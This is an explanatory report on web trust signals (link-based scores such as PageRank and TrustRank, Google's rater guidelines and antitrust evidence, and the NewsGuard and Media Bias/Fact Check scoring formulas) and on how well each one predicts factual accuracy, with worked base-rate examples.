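# Trust signals for web sources and how well they predict factual accuracy

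## What is a trust signal, and how would one test it?

A trust signal is an observable feature of a web page or site that people or machines use as evidence that its content is reliable. Examples include the number of other sites linking to a page, a named author, a published address and a good grade from an organisation that reviews news outlets. Search engines use these features to rank pages, rating services use them to calculate scores, and readers rely on them too, often without noticing.

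Readers rely on trust signals because they cannot check most claims directly. Someone who reads that grapefruit juice interferes with a medicine cannot run the trial herself, and she probably doesn't know enough pharmacology to judge the claim on its merits. *On Verifying the Accuracy of Information* (Fallis, 2004) draws on the philosophy of testimony to list what she can still consider: the authority of the source, whether independent sources agree, whether the claim is plausible and supported, and how the page presents it. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) further divides the judgement of a source into benevolence (whether the speaker is likely to be sincere) and competence (whether the speaker is likely to get things right). A reader cannot see either quality on a screen, only features that may or may not go along with them.

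*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, drafted a list of more than 200 trust signals, and that researchers still haven't agreed on how to sort them. Sorting them by where they come from gives four kinds, which is enough for asking who could fake them.

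- Link-based signals come from the pattern of links between sites. PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, is the famous one.
- Disclosed signals are a site's own statements about who owns it, who pays for it and who writes for it.
- Awarded signals come from an outside rater, such as NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites.
- Text signals come from the writing itself. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) runs five classifiers over an article, for framing, genre, persuasion techniques, subjectivity and machine-generated text.

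In practice people mix them. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, start from two existing lists of dubious websites, add each site's age, its popularity, how often fact-checkers have dealt with it and whether Google has flagged it as a security threat, and combine all of this into one score between 0 and 1. Researchers are also sometimes inconsistent about what a feature measures. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, classify the number of incoming links as an objective indicator of quality, and popularity as a subjective one, but then use the number of links to measure popularity.

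### Accuracy, reliability and perceived credibility

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one word, usually "credibility", for different things. A claim is accurate if it turns out true when someone checks it against an independent standard. A source's reliability is the rate at which its checkable claims prove accurate over time. Perceived credibility is how believable a source seems to people, and it depends on the audience as much as on the source. A reliable site can look shabby, and it can still publish a false claim.

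It also matters whether a signal applies to a claim, a page or a whole domain (the registered name of a website, such as example.org). Most ratings cover domains, but a reader usually wants to know about one claim. A page contains many claims, and a domain may contain thousands of pages. Even if 95% of a domain's claims are true, the false 5% may well cluster in the subject she is reading about.

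The best-known study of perceived credibility is *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002). In the summer of 2002, 2,684 people each looked at two live websites on a similar subject, chose the more credible one and commented on both. The study covered 100 sites in ten categories, from health to sports. Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a third settled disagreements. One comment could count under several topics.

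The look of the site came up in 46.1% of comments, the accuracy of the information in 14.3%, the site's name and reputation in 14.1%, and the identity of whoever ran it in 8.8%. Fewer than 1% of comments mentioned a privacy policy, although people in an earlier national poll had called such policies vital. Nobody mentioned corrections of false information. Even the comments on accuracy were often based on whether the participant recognized the information. One participant, for example, believed a news site because she had already heard its headlines.

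These percentages count what people noticed and wrote down, not how much each feature influenced their choice. The participants came through charities that received five dollars for each supporter who finished, so they were not a representative sample. The web also looked very different in 2002. Some later findings are less gloomy. In a study of online health information summarised by Srba and colleagues, Chang and colleagues found that content accounted for 57.3% of people's decisions and design for only 16.7%.

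The larger limit of the Stanford study is that nobody checked whether the 100 sites were accurate. Fogg and colleagues define credibility as a perceived quality, and they measured that perception. Good design may still predict accuracy, perhaps because careful publishers also hire designers. But the study does show that a feature can persuade people for reasons that have little to do with whether the claims are true, so counting the people a signal persuades doesn't test whether it predicts accuracy.

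### Why a signal can carry information

The usual explanation for why an outward feature would go along with accuracy comes from signalling theory, which developed in economics and biology. A signal carries information when it is harder for an unreliable source to show than for a reliable one. *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft from the MIT Media Lab, gives the example of an elk's antlers, which take strength to carry, so a weak elk cannot manage a large pair.

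A trust signal helps identify accurate sites when it is harder for inaccurate sites to produce. If every site could buy a badge for the same $500, the badge would separate rich sites from poor ones without showing which were accurate. A detailed list of sources under an article is easier for a careful writer to provide, since they already have the list and need only a few minutes to paste it in. Someone who made the story up must invent sources or hope that nobody follows the links.

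Punishment after the fact can also keep a signal honest. In some sparrows, a dark patch of feathers marks a dominant bird. The patch takes little energy to grow, but other birds attack a weak sparrow that has one. Marsili argues that human honesty rests largely on penalties of this kind, because people lose standing when their falsehoods are exposed. The penalty is weaker on the web, where an anonymous author has no standing to lose and an operator with many domains can keep running the others after one is exposed. Marsili cites a single network of more than 400 fake news sites.

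A signal stops separating good from bad when it becomes easy to copy. A clear example comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small online jobs and applicants used to show interest by writing a proposal tailored to the job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26 did. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because tailoring reflected effort and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

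Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of one such tool on the same platform and found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by about 52%. The correlation also fell for letters that people wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell them apart from letters written with it. Employers turned instead to workers' past records on the platform, which are harder to fake.

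One trust signal on the web is the padlock that browsers used to show beside an address. It meant only that the connection was encrypted. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people in the United States for *It builds trust with the customers* and found that 89% misunderstood the padlock. Many thought it meant the site itself was safe. Shown a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop, 74% said they would probably go on with an order when the padlock was there, compared with 50% when it was missing. But by 2023, more than 99% of pages in Google's Chrome browser loaded over encrypted connections. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes Google as acknowledging that nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) displayed the padlock too. Google replaced the icon that year.

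The employers adjusted within a month, while people who saw the padlock hardly did in years. Feedback may explain some of the difference. Employers find out whether the job got done, and Cui and colleagues saw the largest change among those who had hired recently. People who believe a false page may never learn that it was false, which is a reason to test web signals deliberately instead of waiting for readers to adjust.

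### Correlation, base rates and a worked example

Correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. At 1, they always rise and fall together, and at −1, one always falls as the other rises. The base rate is the share of all pages in a sample that are inaccurate. A signal's usefulness depends on both its correlation with accuracy and the base rate, which people tend to forget.

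Take 1,000 pages, of which 50 are inaccurate, and suppose the signal is a named author. The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.

| | No named author | Named author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Accurate | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 315 | 685 | 1,000 |

Of the 315 pages without a named author, 30 (9.5%) are inaccurate, compared with 20 (2.9%) of the 685 pages with one. The signal is informative, since a page without a named author is more than three times as likely to be inaccurate.

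But 285 of the 315 pages that it flags are sound. A reader who refused to use any page without a named author would throw away 30% of the accurate pages to get rid of 60% of the inaccurate ones, and 20 bad pages would still get through with names on them. The correlation between lacking the signal and being inaccurate is

(30 × 665 − 20 × 285) ÷ √(50 × 950 × 315 × 685) ≈ 0.14,

which looks feeble for a feature that triples the risk. Both descriptions are correct. The correlation is low mainly because inaccurate pages are rare here, so most of the pages without a name have nothing wrong with them.

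Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. The signal is missing from 60% of inaccurate pages and 30% of accurate ones, so its absence doubles the odds that a page is inaccurate. Those odds start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and double to 2 to 19, which is 2 chances in 21, or 9.5%.

### What a fair test needs

Filling in the table requires knowing which 50 pages are inaccurate. Finding that out takes the most work, and the standard used has to be independent of the signal. If a rating service gives points for naming authors, then named authors will correlate with high ratings whatever the articles contain. Even a careful design can fail to meet this standard. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that grades a domain from its articles alone, but they scored its grades against those of Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating site. Agreement in such a test shows that the system can reproduce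 the rater's opinion, but it doesn't show whether the rater is right.

Whoever judges accuracy should also not know where the text came from. The Stanford participants saw each site's name and address, and many said they went by reputation. A fact-checker may likewise forgive a loose sentence from a famous publication that she would mark down on an unknown blog, so her accuracy rating would partly reflect reputation. Eldifrawi and colleagues guarded against this by withholding the domain's name from their system. They also tested Llama 3.3, the language model in that system, on articles from 60 of the domains and found that it could not guess the source.

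Finally, the sample needs enough inaccurate pages. If 5% of pages are inaccurate, a random sample of 100 contains about five of them, and one more or one fewer with a named author changes the share of inaccurate pages that name an author by 20 percentage points. The sample also needs accurate pages. Loth and colleagues' list sorts 2,672 domains into fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy and satire, but has no category for reliable sites, so the list alone cannot show how often reliable sites have the same features.

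Testers can get around the shortage of bad pages by collecting them on purpose or making them. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes artificial miniature internets for testing AI agents, in which 43% of the sites have low credibility by design. The designers also left out sites of middling credibility, because models had trouble telling them from the rest. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than judging sites on the real web.

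A sample enriched in this way makes a signal look more predictive than it would be on ordinary pages, unless the tester corrects for it. Suppose 43% of the pages in the worked example were inaccurate, and that 60% of inaccurate pages and 30% of accurate ones still lacked a named author. A page without a named author would then have a 60% chance of being inaccurate, and the correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.30. The shares of inaccurate and accurate pages that lack the signal should stay the same from one mix to another, provided the collected pages resemble ordinary ones. The tester can therefore measure those shares in the enriched sample and recalculate the results using the real base rate.

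The real base rate is uncertain. Marsili cites estimates that fake news makes up between 1% and 19.4% of what people read as news, which is only a rough stand-in for the share of inaccurate pages. Over that range, the chance that a page missing the same signal is wrong would vary from 2% to 32%.

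## How do search engines judge a site's authority?

Search engines can't check the claims on billions of pages, so their engineers look for signals that a computer can measure and that tend to accompany quality. Google's founders used links. The company has since added much more, including thousands of people who grade search results by hand, but it still uses links as part of its measure of quality.

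### PageRank

In the 1990s search engines mostly matched the words in a query with the words on a page, and the results were full of junk. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, complained that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own page in the top ten results when someone searched for its name. They proposed treating links like academic citations, so that a page would score well if many pages linked to it, or if a few pages with high scores did.

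Their formula for the score of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1) ÷ C(T1) + … + PR(Tn) ÷ C(Tn))

- PR(A) is the PageRank of page A.
- T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and PR(T1) is the PageRank of the first of them.
- C(T1) is the number of links going out of T1. Dividing by it splits a page's score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page with five links is worth more than one from an equally important page with 500.
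- d is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks what each page passes on. Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85.
- (1 − d) is the amount every page gets even if nobody links to it, which is 0.15 when d is 0.85.

A's score depends on T1's score, which may in turn depend on A's. A computer therefore starts by giving every page the same score, then applies the formula to all of them repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

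Brin and Page explain the result with a "random surfer", who keeps clicking on links until he gets bored and then jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding him there. In the formula, d is the chance that he follows a link (85%) and 1 − d is the chance that he gets bored and jumps (15%), although Brin and Page call d the chance that he gets bored. The scores of all pages add up to the number of pages under the printed formula, not to one as they write. Dividing the first term by the number of pages corrects the total without changing the order of the results.

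Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With the corrected formula, the first term is 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05, and the scores are

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A ÷ 2

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A ÷ 2 + B)

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
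| Settled | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

(The formula as printed gives scores three times as high: 1.163, 0.644 and 1.192.) A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from C, which has a high score and links only to A. A's score is almost as high as C's, even though C has two incoming links.

This calculation doesn't use the text of the pages. If B explained a medical treatment correctly and C sold a fake cure, C would still score highest, even if A linked to C only to warn people about it. Google's early search engine did use text, including the words in links and the size of the type, but it used them to match pages to queries.

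Brin and Page had a reason to expect links to indicate quality. Yahoo's home page was then a directory that people compiled by hand, and Brin and Page thought it unlikely to link to a poor or broken page. This is the signalling argument again, since a bad page is less likely to get a link from a careful editor. But the argument depends on the editor being careful, and Brin and Page said that PageRank matched people's idea of a page's importance. An important page can still be wrong, so only a test against checked facts can show whether well-linked sites are more accurate.

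### TrustRank and the hand-picked list

Spammers can raise a page's PageRank by creating empty pages that link to it. On the original scale, every page gets at least 0.15, even if nothing links to it, and passes 85% of its score to the pages it links to. An empty page that links only to a spammer's shop therefore adds 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 to the shop's score. A thousand such pages add 127.5, while the average page scores about 1.

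*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) uses the same calculation as PageRank but gives a starting score only to sites on a hand-picked list. Trust then spreads along links, shrinking by 15% at each step and splitting among all the links on a page. A thousand empty pages created to link to a site start with no score, so they have none to pass on.

Links from any site can raise a site's PageRank score, but TrustRank counts links only if a trail of them leads back to the hand-picked list. A site that no such trail reaches scores zero, however popular it is. Popularity still matters, because a site with links from ten trusted sites will usually score higher than a site with one. Brin and Page had already suggested giving the free points to a chosen page or group of pages, and thought this could make the system nearly impossible to mislead.

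TrustRank relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones, which is optimistic because spammers can get good pages to link to theirs. They post links on unmoderated message boards. Some build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam. In a seven-page example from Gyöngyi and colleagues, a bad page with one link from a good page scores 0.13, while one good page scores 0.12 and another scores zero because no page links to it.

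TrustRank did much better than PageRank on the real web, though. The researchers used 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine's August 2003 index. They ran PageRank backwards, so that sites scored well for their outgoing links, to find starting sites from which trust would spread widely. Spam sites crowded the top of that list, partly because some spammers had copied an entire web directory, so the researchers removed every site that the major directories didn't list. Gyöngyi checked 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable organisation, such as a government body, a school or a company. TrustRank therefore starts from a human judgement about who runs a site and uses links to extend that judgement to sites nobody has checked.

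For the test, they ordered all the sites by PageRank, cut the list into 20 groups with equal total scores, and drew 50 sites from each. Of the 1,000 sites drawn, 748 were usable and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the second-highest PageRank group and half of the ninth and tenth. When they grouped the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups had virtually no spam.

Gyöngyi graded the sites himself, after watching professional spam-hunters at work. He looked for attempts to deceive search engines and didn't check whether the sites' claims were true, so a sincere website about a useless diet would have passed. TrustRank also gave a score of zero to all 13 million sites that had no incoming links, more than a third of the total, regardless of their content.

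### Domain Authority and other scores for sale

Google doesn't publish its scores for sites. Moz, a search engine optimization (SEO) software company, sells a substitute called Domain Authority to people trying to get sites to rank higher. According to Free SEO Audit's *What Is Domain Authority?*, the score runs from 1 to 100 and forecasts how likely a site is to rank well in search results.

Because an outside score forecasts ranking, even a perfect score would give a reader only the information already in Google's ranking, and an imperfect one will usually give her less. As an invented example, suppose the score had a correlation of 0.6 with ranking, and ranking had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy. If ranking were the only connection between the score and accuracy, the score's correlation with accuracy would be about 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The score might do better than this, since links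 could be related to accuracy in ways that ranking doesn't capture, but nobody builds the score to test that.

Google warns website owners that some people mistake data from SEO tools for Google's own. The companies that sell these tools have no access to Google's internal ranking data, and their predictions may not come true. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, has also said that Google doesn't use outside authority or spam scores to rank pages. Search Engine Land's *Google: Don't worry about SEO tool scores* gives Domain Authority as an example and calls the belief that Google uses it a "zombie myth".

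That denial is only about other companies' scores, so Google could still have a site-wide score of its own. Free SEO Audit reports that Google has also repeatedly denied having an internal "domain authority", but evidence from Google's antitrust trial makes the second denial harder to interpret.

### What Google asks its raters to look for

Google pays people to judge whether changes to its ranking system improve the results. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, puts the number of raters at about 16,000, citing a Google overview from November 2023. Outside contractors employ all the raters, who must pass a test on Google's *General Guidelines* (2025). The current edition of this manual, from September 2025, is 182 pages long.

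Raters give two kinds of grade. Page Quality runs from Lowest to Highest and depends on how well a page achieves its purpose. Needs Met depends on how well a result serves the person who typed the query, so an excellent page about the wrong thing gets a poor grade. Authority comes into Page Quality, through four considerations that Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T:

- Experience is whether the author has first-hand experience of the subject, such as having used the product under review.
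- Expertise is whether the author has the necessary knowledge or skill. Google's example is advice on rewiring a house, from an electrician or from an enthusiast for antique homes who knows nothing about wiring.
- Authoritativeness is whether people know the author or the site as a go-to source for the topic. For renewing a passport, that is the official government page.
- Trust is whether the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

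Trust matters most, and the other three help raters judge it. Raters give a financial scam a low grade even if the scammer is highly experienced and has a strong reputation among other scammers.

Accuracy is thus part of the definition, and Rijo notes that in March 2024 Google added significant factual inaccuracies to the signs of an untrustworthy page. But Google tells raters to spend "a few minutes" on a page's main content, and the qualifications it lists are experience as an ordinary web user, knowledge of the manual and practice. A rater with that background can spot a page claiming that the earth is flat, but she probably won't notice a wrong drug dose unless she looks it up, so she has to judge the page by who published it.

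### How raters research a site's owner and author

Google asks raters to find out who is responsible for the website and who created the content, because these may be different, as with a newspaper and the reporter who wrote an article. On a forum, a username is enough to identify an author. Raters start with the site's "about us" and contact pages, and expect more detail from a bank than from a humor site.

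Raters then look for what other people say about the site. To research IBM, for instance, a rater searches for "ibm" while excluding every page on ibm.com. News articles, Wikipedia, expert recommendations and independent reviews all count, and raters should believe these independent sources where they contradict the site's description of itself. In one of the manual's examples, a shop selling children's jungle gyms looks respectable, but a search finds a news article about financial fraud and reviews from people who paid and received nothing. For professional authors, raters can consider degrees, work history and citations by others. Google tells raters to ignore traffic figures, which it doesn't regard as evidence of reputation.

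Many small businesses and community groups have hardly any presence on the web, and Google says that finding nothing about them indicates neither high nor low quality. It also accepts that some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. But if a page that needs a high level of trust has no information about who runs the site or who made the content, a rater can give it the lowest grade for that alone.

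Because raters look for disclosed owners and named authors, Page Quality grades can't serve as an independent standard for testing those two features.

### Health, money and other risky topics

Google applies stricter standards to what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could seriously damage someone's health, finances or safety, or harm society. Elections and public institutions come under this heading too. Google treats the category as a spectrum:

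| Clearly included | In between | Not included, or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami evacuation routes | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Buying prescription drugs | Review of a car | Buying pencils |

A rater can classify a topic by asking whether a careful person would consult an expert to avoid harm, or whether most people would be content with asking a friend.

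On the risky topics, a page has to agree with well-established expert consensus, and a site's reputation depends on what experts in the field think of it. Pages based on personal experience can still get a high grade, such as a forum where patients describe how they cope with treatment for liver cancer, but information on the treatment options and how long patients survive with each should come from experts. Expert consensus can be wrong, but for a rater with a few minutes it is surely a better guide than her own opinion.

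### What happens to the grades

Google states that no single rating can move a page in its results, and that people could never rate every page on the web. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, explained in court in October 2023 how the company combines ratings. As Rijo describes it, Google turns the ratings of individual results into a figure for each query, then averages those figures over a sample of queries to get an "information satisfaction" score between 0 and 100.

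In a side-by-side test, raters compare the results with and without a proposed change. Google ran 124,942 of these in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic, and made 4,781 changes to Search.

Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia altogether would lower the satisfaction score by about half a point. If so, the score could rise while accuracy on some subject fell. For example, a change that let through a few more false medical pages would hardly affect the overall score, and engineers could miss the problem unless they looked at medical queries separately.

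Google says it also uses the grades as examples of helpful and unhelpful results to improve its systems, and Rijo reports that court records show some ranking systems learning from them. So rater grades influence the order of results, but only through what a system learns from many of them at once. The manual doesn't specify how much weight a named author or a good reputation has in the ranking. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) quotes Mueller as saying in May that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". However, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*, reports that Google's advice for website owners now includes an explanation of how raters judge main content.

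### What the antitrust trial revealed

The best public evidence about Google's ranking system comes from *United States v. Google*. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, accusing Google of illegally keeping a monopoly on search. A federal judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) explains that Google's exclusive deals had kept rivals from getting the queries and data they needed to compete. The lawyers therefore had to establish what Google does with that data, and engineers who would normally have kept quiet had to explain their work.

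Two of the exhibits are interview notes. Search Engine World's *Google's Search Algorithm* identifies the interviewees as Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim, another Google engineer. According to notes that the US Department of Justice published, Google combines over 100 "raw" signals into top-level ones. Signals in the notes include Q* ("Q star"), Google's measure of a document's quality. PageRank is still one of the factors in quality. A separate signal, Navboost, measures how often people clicked on a particular result for a particular query over the last 13 months.

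In the interview notes, also from the US Department of Justice, Kim describes Q* as largely static and related mostly to the site rather than to the query, and PageRank as a signal of "distance from a known good source". What Google now calls PageRank therefore sounds more like TrustRank, which uses known good sources, than like Brin and Page's original formula, which doesn't. However, the notes don't include the name TrustRank or an explanation of how Google chooses the good sources.

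Kim thought that outsiders could easily reverse engineer Q* because it changes so little. That would explain some of Google's secrecy, since a signal soon stops being useful once people know how to copy it. A quality score that applies mostly to a whole site gives a new page on a respected site a head start before anyone has judged what it says, which is one reason people pay to publish there.

In the remedies opinion, as quoted by PPC Land, the judge wrote that PageRank captures a page's quality and authoritativeness from the frequency and importance of the links to it. According to Briefly's *Court Documents On Google Search Index, Spam Score, PageRank & Glue*, the judge also wrote that most of the quality signal comes "from the webpage itself". That seems to conflict with Kim's remark about the site, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Google may work out a site's score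 from the text of its pages, or the judge may only have meant to distinguish web pages from data about users.

Older documents give more weight to people's behavior. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces slides for a staff meeting in late 2016, including the line "we hardly look at documents. We look at people." If people reacted well to a result, Google assumed it was good. The slide calls this a gross simplification, and it is now ten years old. Another Google slide calls the connection between user behavior and the quality of results "tenuous", and lists page quality, popularity and authority as separate aspects of search quality. That separation makes sense because people will click on false information.

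### What the search trade has inferred

SEO writers have studied these documents closely, but their summaries often mix the documents' contents with their own conclusions. Hobo Web, for example, describes Q* as an assessment of a whole domain's trustworthiness, with distance from "seed sites" and human ratings among its inputs. The exhibits support a quality score that depends mostly on the site, and a PageRank based on distance from good sources. Calling the result a trust score for domains goes beyond that evidence. Kim said "largely", which leaves room for differences between pages on the same site, and he didn't say that Google calculates one number per domain.

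Zyppy's *Content Effort* points out that leaked internal Google documentation includes a field named siteAuthority. The name suggests that Google has stored some site-wide measure of authority, which is fair to weigh against the company's denials. But the name doesn't show how Google calculates the value, how much it matters, or whether the ranking system still uses it. The denials could also be consistent with the field if Google has a site-level quality score but doesn't consider it the same thing as "domain authority".

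Marie Haynes, an SEO consultant, lists "quality measures including authoritativeness" among the signals that Google stores for each page. The list also includes any other signal that the Technical Committee recommends, and the judge set up that committee to help enforce the ruling. The list therefore looks more like a legal description of data for Google to share than an engineer's account of its index. Search Engine Roundtable warns more generally that some statements in the court documents came from people outside Google and may not describe how Search works today.

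The court ordered Google to share part of its index and some data on user behavior with qualified competitors. But Hougen reports in *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* that Google doesn't have to share the ranking it uses to determine the quality of each page. Outside researchers therefore can't test whether the accurate pages in a fact-checked sample have higher Q* scores. They have to make do with signals they can observe, such as links, or with the scores that companies like Moz sell.

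## How do rating services and certificates score a source?

Google does not publish its quality scores, but the best-known rating services publish their methods. Anyone can work out how much of a site's grade depends on what the site discloses about itself and how much on whether someone has checked its claims.

### NewsGuard's nine tests

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine tests for news and information sites. For each test, a site gets all the points or none.

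| Test | What the site has to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Not publish false or egregiously misleading content "at a significant level" | 22 |
| Responsible gathering | Report fairly, using several sources and preferably first-hand ones | 18 |
| Corrections | Correct errors regularly and openly | 12.5 |
| News and opinion | Keep the two apart, and admit to any point of view | 12.5 |
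| Headlines | Avoid headlines that the article doesn't bear out | 10 |
| Ownership and financing | Say who owns and funds the site | 7.5 |
| Advertising labels | Make clear which content is paid for | 7.5 |
| Who is in charge | Name someone who makes editorial decisions, and give a way to reach the site | 5 |
| Content creators | Name the writers, with contact details or a biography | 5 |

NewsGuard counts everything down to headlines as credibility, worth 75 points in all, and the rest as transparency, worth 25.

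The false-content test carries the most weight and leaves a lot to judgment. NewsGuard used to ask whether a site "repeatedly" published false content, and its *FAQ* still says so. A site now fails if it publishes false content at a level that NewsGuard judges to show a clear disregard for accuracy. The new wording seems fairer to big publishers, since even a careful outlet with hundreds of stories a day will get things wrong repeatedly. But the result is an informed opinion about a site's reliability rather than a measurement, because NewsGuard gives no error rate at which a site fails, and its published process doesn't include checking a random sample of claims.

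NewsGuard's corrections test looks for at least one published correction a year, regardless of whether the site has a written corrections policy. This is a sensible way to check whether a site actually corrects its mistakes, but a small site that made none all year could lose 12.5 points for having nothing to correct.

Some tests don't apply to every site. A site without advertising still gets the 7.5 points for labelling ads, and a site without headlines still gets the 10 points for honest headlines. Satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' posts get a written description but no score.

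An analyst with training in journalism grades each site and writes a report on it, which NewsGuard calls a Nutrition Label. If the site looks likely to fail a test, the analyst asks it for comment first. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label. NewsGuard aims to refresh every rating once a year. It has about 50 analysts for more than 35,000 sources, which is about 700 sources per analyst, or three every working day. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the total includes podcasts, television networks and sources on social media, so one review may cover several of them. Even so, an analyst can't have time to check more than a small fraction of what a large site publishes.

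### What the points add up to

| Score | NewsGuard's label |
|---|---|
| 100 | High Credibility |
| 75–99 | Generally Credible |
| 60–74 | Credible with Exceptions |
| 40–59 | Proceed with Caution |
| 0–39 | Proceed with Maximum Caution |

The four transparency tests are worth 7.5 + 7.5 + 5 + 5 = 25 points out of 100, so a site that fails all four but passes everything else scores 75 and is rated "Generally Credible". A site that passes only those four scores 25, which puts it in the bottom band.

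Researchers have long used a NewsGuard score of 60 as the pass mark, because NewsGuard used to show a green icon for sites at 60 or above and a red one for sites below. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* explains that the company dropped the colors because they hid the difference between, say, a 65 and a 95. NewsGuard still describes sites below 60 as unreliable, and advertisers can still use that cutoff to decide where to place ads.

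A site therefore can't pass on transparency alone or fail solely for lacking it, but transparency can decide the outcome for a site with a mixed record on the five credibility tests. Of the 32 possible combinations of passes and fails on those tests, four give the site at least 60 points without any transparency points, 15 leave it below 60 even with all 25, and in the other 13 the outcome depends on its transparency score.

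A site that fails NewsGuard's test for false content would lose 22 points, plus another 18 for responsible gathering, because NewsGuard lists the first failure as a reason for the second. If it passed everything else, it would score 60 and be rated "Credible with Exceptions". If it then removed its writers' names, it would score 55 and NewsGuard would call it unreliable, although its false stories had not changed. In practice, such a site would probably fail on corrections too, since leaving serious falsehoods uncorrected is a reason to fail that test. It would then score 47.5 even with full disclosure.

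It is hard to tell how many sites score close enough to the cutoff for this to matter. In a study of Pennsylvania news outlets, NewsGuard judged 70% highly credible, and those averaged 93.4 points, so most outlets there scored well above the cutoff.

Transparency points are also the easiest to gain. A site that starts naming its owner, editor and writers can gain 17.5 points without reporting any more carefully. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. When the count was 500, Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, described the improvement more modestly, as sites tweaking their online presence with some extra information. NewsGuard awards these points for disclosing the names, though editors may also take more care once readers know who they are.

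Where reporters risk arrest or violence, a professional newsroom may have to withhold their names, which limits its NewsGuard score to 95 out of 100. NewsGuard admits that this is a weakness of its system but keeps the rule because it thinks journalists should generally stand behind their work.

### Media Bias/Fact Check's formula

Media Bias/Fact Check, whose grades Eldifrawi and colleagues used as their answer key, relies more on other people's fact-checking. Its factual grade comes from a score between 0 and 10, on which 0 is best. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, a reviewer scores the source from 0 to 10 on each of four things and takes a weighted average:

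score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

- Failed fact checks count one point each, up to ten. Only the last five years count, and a source can wipe out a failure by correcting the error. A source that promotes pseudoscience or conspiracy theories gets at least 5.
- Sourcing is how well the source backs up its claims with credible references.
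- Transparency covers five items: an "about" page, the owner, the funding, the authors and the location.
- One-sidedness includes leaving out opposing views and using loaded language.

| Score | Factual grade |
|---|---|
| 0 | Very High |
| 0.1–1.9 | High |
| 2.0–4.4 | Mostly Factual |
| 4.5–6.4 | Mixed |
| 6.5–8.4 | Low |
| 8.5–10 | Very Low |

In Media Bias/Fact Check's own example, where lower scores are better, a source has four failed fact checks and scores 6 for sourcing, 7 for transparency and 6 for one-sidedness. Its weighted total is 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which earns a grade of Mixed. If the same source disclosed everything, its total would drop to 3.70 and its grade would rise to Mostly Factual, even though it would still have four failed fact checks.

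At the extremes, the formula gives very different sources the same rating. A source that discloses nothing and has perfect marks otherwise scores 2.5, while one with ten or more failed fact checks and perfect marks otherwise scores 4.0. Both are rated Mostly Factual, although a real source is unlikely to fail that many fact checks with perfect sourcing.

Media Bias/Fact Check can penalize a lack of disclosure more heavily than NewsGuard does, though. It can classify a source as "Questionable" when nobody can establish who owns it, funds it or writes for it, and that label automatically brings a low credibility rating.

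The most heavily weighted item in Media Bias/Fact Check's formula counts failed fact checks instead of measuring how often a source is wrong. A national newspaper has many more chances to fail than a local blog because it publishes far more stories and attracts far more fact-checkers. A blog that no fact-checker has examined gets a perfect 0 unless Media Bias/Fact Check's own reviewers notice something false. They read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each source, and more when something looks odd. If 5% of a site's stories were false, five stories picked at random would all be true 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

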